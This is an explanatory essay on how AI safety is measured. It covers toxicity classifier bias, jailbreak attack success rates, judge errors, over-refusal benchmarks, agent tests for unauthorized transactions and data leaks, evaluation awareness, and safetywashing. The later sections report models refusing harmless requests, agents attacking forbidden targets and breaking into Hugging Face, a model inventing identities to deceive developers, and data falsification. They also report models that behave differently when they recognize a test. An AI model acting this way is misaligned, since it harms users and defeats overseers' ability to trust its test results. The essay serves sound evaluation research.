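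Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", apparently because the word "gay" appeared so often in abusive comments. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to reduce it. But later studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that the tool too often flagged African American English, writing by LGBTQ people and reclaimed slurs. Academic classifiers have shown the same bias against African American English.

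The tool can also miss hate when the wording is polite. A claim that some group is poor because its members don't value education contains no swearing or threats, so a classifier that relies on such words may not flag it. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins built a test set of toxic language that classifiers had tended to miss, and found serious gaps in several categories.

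Toxicity scores can differ even more between languages. One study found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Another found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A model could therefore appear much safer in Hindi than in English while producing insults equally often in both.

These errors affect comparisons between models because models differ in what they write about and how. A model that tells a warm story about a gay couple may get a higher toxicity score than one that avoids the subject. Outsiders can measure these differences in scores but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw never fully documented who labelled the training data or what the labellers saw.

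### When the filter is also the judge

Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. If they also use it to test the finished model, the test can't reveal the filter's mistakes. Suppose the classifier flags harmless posts in African American English and misses politely worded hate. The model then learns less of the dialect and more of the hate than it would with an accurate filter. When the classifier scores the model's output, it finds little of the dialect to flag and misses the hate again, so the model's good score is partly a result of the classifier's mistakes.

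Surana and colleagues' test of DExperts, a method for steering a model away from toxic text, has a similar weakness. DExperts uses two helper models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones, to adjust the probability of each possible next token:

P(token) ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

With α set to 1.5, as in the study, a token with a 2% probability under the expert and 8% under the anti-expert has its weight cut to an eighth. At this setting, every output on RealToxicityPrompts scored below 0.5 for toxicity, as did 98.5% of outputs on ToxiGen, a set of subtler prompts about minority groups. But the expert and anti-expert were trained on a Jigsaw dataset, and Jigsaw's classifier scored the outputs. Open insults probably did become rarer, but the 98.5% is less convincing because the classifier is worst at detecting subtle hate.

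The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that human judgements and automated toxicity scores differ more after developers have tried to make a model less toxic.

### The case for a common tool

Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, so a student could run the same test as a large company. Because so many researchers used it, readers could compare results across studies. Without it, researchers often had to pay people to read abuse, which can harm them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective did better than academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, and that its flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors did.

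An imperfect toxicity scorer can still rank models. If it makes the same errors on every model's output, the gaps between scores shrink but the order stays the same, much as it does with random label errors in a benchmark. This holds reasonably well for large differences and for similar models scored on the same day. It doesn't hold for models that write in different dialects and languages, or for scores from different years, where a common standard would have been most useful.

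Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective after it closes. Researchers can't use the archive to score what a new model writes.

### Possible replacements

The most popular open classifier is Detoxify, trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. Anyone can download a fixed version and get the same score years later. But its definition of toxicity is much like Perspective's, it covers only seven languages, and it tends to treat swearing as toxic regardless of intent. Using OpenAI's free moderation service would again make evaluators dependent on a model that a company can change. "Guard" models such as Llama Guard let evaluators supply their own definition in a prompt. This makes the definition explicit, but evaluators who write different prompts are measuring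 different things.

Automated judges seem to agree with people better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They then tried 120 judges, made by combining ten models, three prompts and four rating scales:

| Method | Typical error in the average rating | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
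| Perspective | 0.82 too low | Not after 2026 |
| Detoxify | 1.03 too low | Yes, with the same version |
| Automated judges | 0.16 in either direction | Yes, with downloadable weights and a published prompt |
| Human panel | Used as the reference | Labels can be kept, but a new panel may disagree |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. They estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, but the researchers rescaled those probabilities and treated them as ratings of how toxic it is. A mildly rude sentence could correctly receive a low probability and a middling rating. In addition, a language model wrote all the sentences, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters.

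The rating scale and the choice of judge model can also affect scores. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mainly because judges rated too high on a scale from −3 to 3. Changing only the model shifted the average by up to 0.53 points. No model was best for every combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the 12 combinations but ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the error by 35%.

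Good overall agreement with human raters can also hide a bias that changes a study's conclusion. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared automated judges with crowd ratings on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word, but 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

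People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering someone. As a result, toxicity as rated by the judge, Haiku, rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, whereas the crowd's ratings showed a slight fall of 0.12. Changing "you" to the third person in a sample removed about two thirds of the false rise. Haiku was wrong about the trend even though its verdicts were consistent, with only 2.4% changing when Yue and Vance ran a sample again.

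Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot conversations, even though chatbots address their users all the time. But an evaluator could only learn that by checking against human labels, and other judges may have biases that nobody has looked for. Yue and Vance correct the judge using human labels for a sample of the data. A thousand labels were enough to rule out the false trend.

Human panels also have limits. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, agreement between individual raters was only 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.86 when people rated how positive or negative a sentence was. Averaging 15 ratings gives a more stable score but hides cases in which members of an insulted group see something that other raters miss. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to report such disagreements.

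For most evaluators, the best available choice is probably a downloadable judge model with a published prompt, plus human labels on some of the outputs they are testing. The scoring would at least be repeatable, and comparing it with the human labels would reveal the judge's errors.

### Whether the scores still separate models

Toxicity scores can still show how training changes open models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) used about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to compare ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason step by step. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for versions trained with reinforcement learning and 41.9% for versions fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Telling the models not to be toxic lowered the chat models' score to 13.5%, but the fine-tuned versions still scored 40.9%. Small flaws in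 Perspective are unlikely to explain gaps this large, but differences in how the models respond to an unfinished sentence could explain part of them.

There is much less evidence about leading commercial models. Kini and colleagues found no toxicity results in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3. Research on reducing toxicity often uses much older models. For example, *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) tests its method on GPT-2, GPT-J and two versions of Mistral-7B.

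When chat models refuse every toxic request, toxicity scores can end up measuring how they refuse. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 30 prompts asking for insults, threats and other abuse. All four refused every time, yet their average scores ranged from 0.050 for Claude Haiku to 0.085 for Mistral 7B. The scoring program gave 0.05 to any reply containing a phrase such as "I can't" and sent the rest to Claude Haiku, one of the models being tested, to judge. The researchers still ranked the models and attributed Mistral's last place to its longer, more apologetic refusals.

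HELM found toxic replies too rare on ordinary tasks to rank models well, and the same is probably true of good chat models today. If 0.1% of one model's replies are toxic and 0.2% of another's are, an evaluator needs about 11,500 replies from each just to make the margin of error as small as the difference. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would also produce five to ten times as many false alarms as there are toxic replies.

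## What safety test scores measure

A toxicity score measures little once a chat model refuses every abusive request, so safety testers count refusals instead. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests, such as requests for malware, that the model fulfils. Testers also send adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, which people or programs write to get past a model's safety training. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that draw a forbidden response, according to a judge.

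A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on both. Testers therefore also need the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The last row of this table is invented:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2% | 15% | 8% |

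Studies define refusal differently. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) has human labellers count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has a separate category for partial refusals. If a model fully answers 85 of 100 harmless requests, partly answers 10 and refuses 5, its over-refusal rate is 5% or 15%, depending on whether partial answers count as refusals.

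### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose a company reports that 15% of attacks on its model succeeded. The figure describes one set of attacks, but readers take it as an estimate of how easily people could misuse the model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that it estimates a probability that depends on the success criteria (which responses count as harmful), the range of harmful requests, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and the system's settings. Two rates are comparable only if these match and the test measures the probability accurately. Wallach co-authored the paper, which applies the claim-first view to attacks.

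A safety test can have precise success criteria and still not measure safety. If an evaluator defined a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus", a program could apply that definition perfectly, but the score would only measure how many responses contained that word.

A safety test can also include requests that don't break the rules it is meant to test. One published comparison of attacks used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, and models fulfilled between 31% and 52% of them with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that did not break the rules under any reasonable reading, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a failure of OpenAI's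 safeguards.

Developers sometimes change the mix of prompts in a safety test on purpose. For its GPT-5.2 system card (a document describing a new model's tests and risks), OpenAI dropped the jailbreak prompts that all its models had consistently handled safely. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but it also raises their failure rates. For example, a model that fails 20 of 1,000 prompts has a failure rate of 2%. If the developer removes 800 prompts that every model passes, the same 20 failures are out of 200 prompts, and the rate is 10%.

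Another kind of selection favours new models. OpenAI built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If two equally safe models each fail 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated, then on a test made up of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one about 5% of the time. OpenAI warns that older models should be expected to score low on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because attack programs wrote those prompts to defeat those models. Half the prompts came from a program that had supplied no training data for Astra, which makes them a good check on whether Astra learned only to resist familiar attacks but doesn't remove the selection effect.

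A safety test score depends on which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved organizations, so a jailbreak score for one doesn't apply to the other.

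SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a safety score can depend on which safeguards are active. SecureBio, an outside tester, asked OpenAI's model for help evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that detect dangerous biology. Variants with full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. The first result revealed a weakness in the model's own training, but it would have been a poor estimate of what the public could get from the finished product.

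### One attempt or many

A single-attempt rate is the share of harmful requests that get a rule-breaking response on one try, while a best-of-many rate is the share that get at least one such response over several tries. The arithmetic is the same as for toxic continuations. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

A study of attacks on a Llama 2 model reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which had 392 attempts at each request, and 31% for an established method, which was scored on one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

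They reran part of the study with 100 requests and 49 settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the randomness of the replies. An invented example shows how this can happen. At one setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, so both rates are 20%. At another, 20 requests each succeed on 80% of attempts and the other 80 on 5%. The single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%.

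Repeating a request can therefore produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model the 160 requests from the earlier comparison, unaltered, 50 times each, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best attack in that comparison scored 88% (±4 points), and most of the others scored far lower. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-many success rate for a new attack should show that it beats repetition.

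The single-attempt rate is closer to what happens when somebody asks once, while the best-of-many rate is closer to what a determined attacker can achieve. The Astra card gives a best-of-many rate for indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or file that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. Some scenarios are surely more vulnerable than others, so the average per attempt must be higher than 0.6%. A company that published only the single-attempt rate could still report a much smaller number without having a safer model.

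### When the judge is wrong

An automated judge usually decides which responses are harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests had a success rate of 100% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model read the answers. An informal human review put the rate at 42%. Some replies without a refusal were probably incoherent or useless.

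*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods with human labels. When it scores the judges' yes-or-no verdicts, it counts partial successes as successes. A stricter rule would lower the success rate even if the responses stayed the same.

If the criteria are settled, the effect of a judge's mistakes on a single-attempt rate is easy to calculate:

observed rate = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

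Here a is the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful.

Take two systems with a true rate of 10%, and a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses from both. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses from the first system and 15% from the second. The observed rates are

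0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5%

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 22.5%

A judge's errors can make one system look much less safe than another when both produce harmful responses at the same rate, even if the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones.

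A judge's error rate can differ between models and between attacks. In tests of one attack, judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Some attacks also confuse a model into writing nonsense that a judge mistakes for compliance. OpenAI traced some of GPT-5.2's apparent jailbreak failures to the grader, and in its GPT-5.5 card it blamed one score on requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

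If people label a sample of the responses, evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates for each system and reverse the formula:

a = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

After correction, both observed rates above become 10%. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If an evaluator estimates a 5% false-positive rate from 200 harmless responses, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points. The first system's true rate could therefore be from about 7% to 13%, before allowing for other sources of error.

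Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a perfectly safe model will have a measured best-of-50 attack success rate of about 39%.

### Shared tests, and tests for refusing too much

Companies could avoid some of these mismatches by using the same test. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a shared test for the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and invasions of privacy. An automated system judges the responses, and each product gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to break the rules, while the lower grades depend on how a product compares with reference models. To work out how often a "Good" product gives a harmful answer, a reader therefore also needs the reference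 models' rate.

An earlier version of the AILuminate benchmark, released in 2024, came with a list of flaws that could create a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate, and that many more flaws emerged during that work. A common test can standardize the criteria, the requests and the number of attempts, but it can't guarantee that the judge makes the same mistakes on every product. The grade also depends only on bad answers, so a product that refused everything would be graded Excellent. One good grade is also limited evidence, since Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often ranked models differently from one another.

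The best-known test for over-refusal is XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), XSTest's creators attribute such refusals to models reacting to particular words rather than to the meaning of a sentence. A successor called XSB, from *Beyond Over-Refusal*, expands the original ten types of prompt to 12 and labels the words likely to trigger a refusal in each of its 580 prompts. Some of its requests are unsafe, so a model can't do well on the whole set by answering everything. A companion test uses longer conversations to check whether a model takes earlier messages into account.

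On OR-Bench, a larger test, safer models tended to over-refuse more, and Desai and colleagues saw the same pattern. A drop in harmful compliance may only mean that a developer has made the model more cautious about everything, so it helps to report over-refusal and harmful compliance together, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does in its audit of many models. The trade-off doesn't always hold, however. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the new model handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

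Prompts with alarming words still only approximate what users ask. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sometimes caught harmless questions and were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure includes blocks that Anthropic intended, so it isn't an over-refusal rate. The safeguards also pass the question to a less capable model, which may answer it, so the figure isn't strictly a refusal rate either.

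Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. So most of the earlier blocks had probably blocked work that Anthropic was willing to allow. XSTest could hardly have revealed this, because a biologist's questions may resemble dangerous research without containing any alarming words.

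### Agents that take actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by sending a confidential file to the wrong person. For the Astra card, OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems, and gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It counted how often they did something the user hadn't authorized. It also repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask, which its users get by default:

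| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak, no policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leak, with policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Sol's overall rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it. The comparison with the policy is more relevant for people using the products as sold. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

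An agent that did nothing would score zero in all six rows, just as a chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI designed every task so that it can be completed safely, so a natural measure to report alongside these scores is how often the agent does so.

Results for agents also depend heavily on the situation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives agents extremely hard security puzzles and places an easier target nearby that they have no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, so the rate also seems to depend on the setting.

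A similar test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more worrying result. AISI gave Astra hard simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the intended limits of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Some of its actions were elaborate, such as inventing identities to deceive the developers of simulated open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra exceeded the limits in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test did find zero, but it covered only two planted targets, and OpenAI warns in the card that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

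Readers can judge such limits only if developers describe their tests. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about one internal test, which measures false statements rather than safety, and omits even the number of questions. OpenAI also cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. Trends in a company's published safety scores over several years therefore probably reflect, in part, changes like these.

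### When a model recognizes the test

A safety test may reveal less about a model's usual behavior if the model recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and testers can often see it in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, it found remarks showing evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting was 27.7%.

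Astra did well on Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested, the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on November 17, reports that the model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. They found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The two companies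 measure different things, so these results don't show whose models are more aware.

To see what awareness does to a score, let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test. Let b₁ be its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and b₀ its rate in the others:

observed rate = q · b₁ + (1 − q) · b₀

A model should seldom suspect a test in real use, so the rate that matters is b₀, how often it fails when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose the observed failure rate is 3.4% and the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction q of the tests, b₀ is 3.4%/(1 − q), which is 6.8% when q is one half and 34% when q is nine tenths. A perfect score can be even less informative. If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognizes 990 of them, only the other ten are evidence about its normal behaviour, and they are consistent with a true failure rate as high as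 26%.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI noticed that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they don't exist, the 12% overstates the danger. But models from other companies have wrongly described real environments as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model's belief that nothing is real is not much protection. cheema complains that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in either direction. Without an estimate, readers know they should trust the alignment results less, but not how much to adjust them.

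OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like contaminated tests. The comparison is apt because in both cases a good result may not carry over to new situations. The test itself has to look like ordinary work, since hiding the questions doesn't stop a model from reasoning about how it will be graded.

OpenAI tried this with 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. It replayed each conversation up to the last step and let Sol and Astra continue from there, with another model simulating the software's responses. When a judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol.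 But when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

This is better evidence than the artificial tests provide, but it covers only awareness that a model puts into words. The monitor also makes errors, and it relies on reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's misbehaviour was less than half its rate for Sol's, this gap could have appeared even if the two models misbehaved equally often. A difference that large may be unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of Astra's lead.

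## Whether the extra measures add information and how to combine them

Using every measure described so far would produce a dozen or more scores for each model, and some might only repeat accuracy. HELM's robustness and fairness scores correlated so closely with accuracy that its team dropped them from HELM Lite. Such repetition matters more in safety tests, because if larger models automatically do better on a "safety" test, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice and developed a way to check which tests allow it.

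### Comparing safety scores with general capability

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

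capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of pattern after fine-tuning.

Finally, they calculated Spearman's rho between the capability score and each safety test, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. The researchers counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

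| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by a model | 0.787 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias when the text gives the answer | 0.768 |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes from users | 0.621 |
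| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.314 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventures | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

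About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability, and a test's name or intended purpose was a poor guide to whether it did. In the BBQ benchmark, more capable models did better on the clear questions but somewhat worse on the ambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind had reported performance on the clear questions as a safety result, although BBQ includes them only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

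Sometimes the metric is responsible, rather than the questions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. For right-or-wrong answers, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the model's confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Across the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 0.955, compared with 0.201 for a measure that uses only the first part.

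These figures are less precise than they look. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.90 for MT-Bench and from about −0.63 to 0.08 for human-written jailbreaks. Many of the models came from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The newest models the researchers list, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, date from spring 2024, before companies began selling models trained to reason at length. Desai and colleagues' 2026 study, a partial check on newer models, also found that BBQ accuracy followed reasoning ability and that refusal tests contained information that a single ability score did not capture.

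### What a correlation can't settle

A test that correlates highly with capability can still add information. MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787 leaves about 38% of the variance in the models' ranks unexplained, since 1 − 0.787² is 0.38. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to over a hundred billion, and almost any two tests would correlate across a range that wide. Capability would be a much poorer guide to MT-Bench scores for someone choosing between two leading models of similar ability.

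Correlation, like a ranking, also doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough to use. Ren and colleagues sensibly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that won't disappear as models grow, but that isn't a reason for a company to stop testing its product for the others.

The weapons test shows that a benchmark can largely repeat the capability score without being useful for safetywashing. Its correlation with capability is negative and stronger than MT-Bench's, so it adds even less information to the capability score. But because more capable models score worse on it, a company can't use it to pass off capability as safety. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a capable model, that model won't fit the usual pattern, and only running the test will show this.

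A low correlation, for its part, may only mean that a test is noisy. A random number generator would have a correlation of about zero with capability. More generally, noise shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If a safety test has a reliability of 0.25 and the capability score is free of noise, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4, at the border of what Ren and colleagues call low. They acknowledge that a low correlation is not evidence of quality. Before treating a weakly correlated test as new information, an evaluator should run it twice and check whether the two sets of scores agree.

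### Capability or size

The "capability" in these results may largely be size. Among base models, the capability score had a correlation of 0.965 with the computing power used in training. MT-Bench's correlation with computing power was 0.798, slightly higher than its correlation with capability. Partial correlation estimates what remains of a link between x and y once a third quantity, z, is held fixed:

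partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz)/√((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The partial correlation between MT-Bench and capability would be about 0.11 if the 0.965 also held for chat models, and 0.26 if the figure for chat models were 0.90. Either way, most of the link would come from computing power. The calculation is rough because computing power is known or estimated for only 21 of the 26 chat models.

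Kearns explains why statistical methods keep producing a factor that tracks model size. Psychologists assume that a few hidden abilities produce a person's test scores, and they estimate those abilities from correlations between the scores. Their method doesn't account for size because people don't have parameter counts. When researchers apply it to language models, size affects nearly every score, so the main "ability" becomes a proxy for size. Computer scientists instead use principal component analysis to reduce benchmark scores to a few numbers, which they use to predict other scores. This method has the same problem with size, and it also treats every benchmark score as exact, so it partly fits noise.

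Kearns's own model combines the two approaches. Size influences each capability, and the capabilities influence the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. Suppose models with 8 billion parameters typically get 42% on a logic test and those with 70 billion get 63%. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores 50% is better at logic than its size suggests, and a 70-billion-parameter model that scores 60% is worse. If models that score above what their size suggests on one logic test also tend to do so on others, that is evidence of a separate logical ability. On a large set of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kearns's model fitted better than the psychologists' method on measures that penalize needless complexity, and the size factor disappeared.

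Anyone using a model will still prefer the one that scores 60%. Kearns's argument matters for what people conclude from a correlation. Scores on a safety test may correlate with capability across models of all sizes only because developers also trained their larger models more carefully in other ways. Comparing models of the same size would help show whether this is the reason.

### Averages and weights

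Overlap between tests also affects how to combine them. If five of six tests measure roughly the same ability, a plain average gives that ability five sixths of the weight.

A weighted score multiplies each result by a chosen weight and adds them up. The plain average uses equal weights, which are no more neutral than any others. Suppose model A gets 85% of questions right and refuses 97% of harmful requests, while model B gets 80% right and refuses 99.5%. The averages are 91.0 and 89.75, so A wins, even though it fulfils six times as many harmful requests. Equal weights make one point of accuracy worth one point of refusals. B wins if a point of refusals is worth more than two points of accuracy. The choice of units can decide the winner, as it can in scores that combine quality and cost.

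Weights can also come from data. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, gave each of about 21,000 benchmark questions its own weight. They adjusted the weights until the total scores put pairs of models in the same order as a target ranking, then applied them to larger models that had not been used to set the weights. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation with a helpfulness ranking rose from 0.15 to 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best single task.

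The helpfulness ranking came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer, rather than from people using the models. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation reached only 0.33. Learned weights therefore reproduce the preferences built into the target, whether it comes from people or a reward model. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, though the researchers found that 20 models could be enough if one knew which to pick.

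### Mean win rate and the models that shouldn't matter

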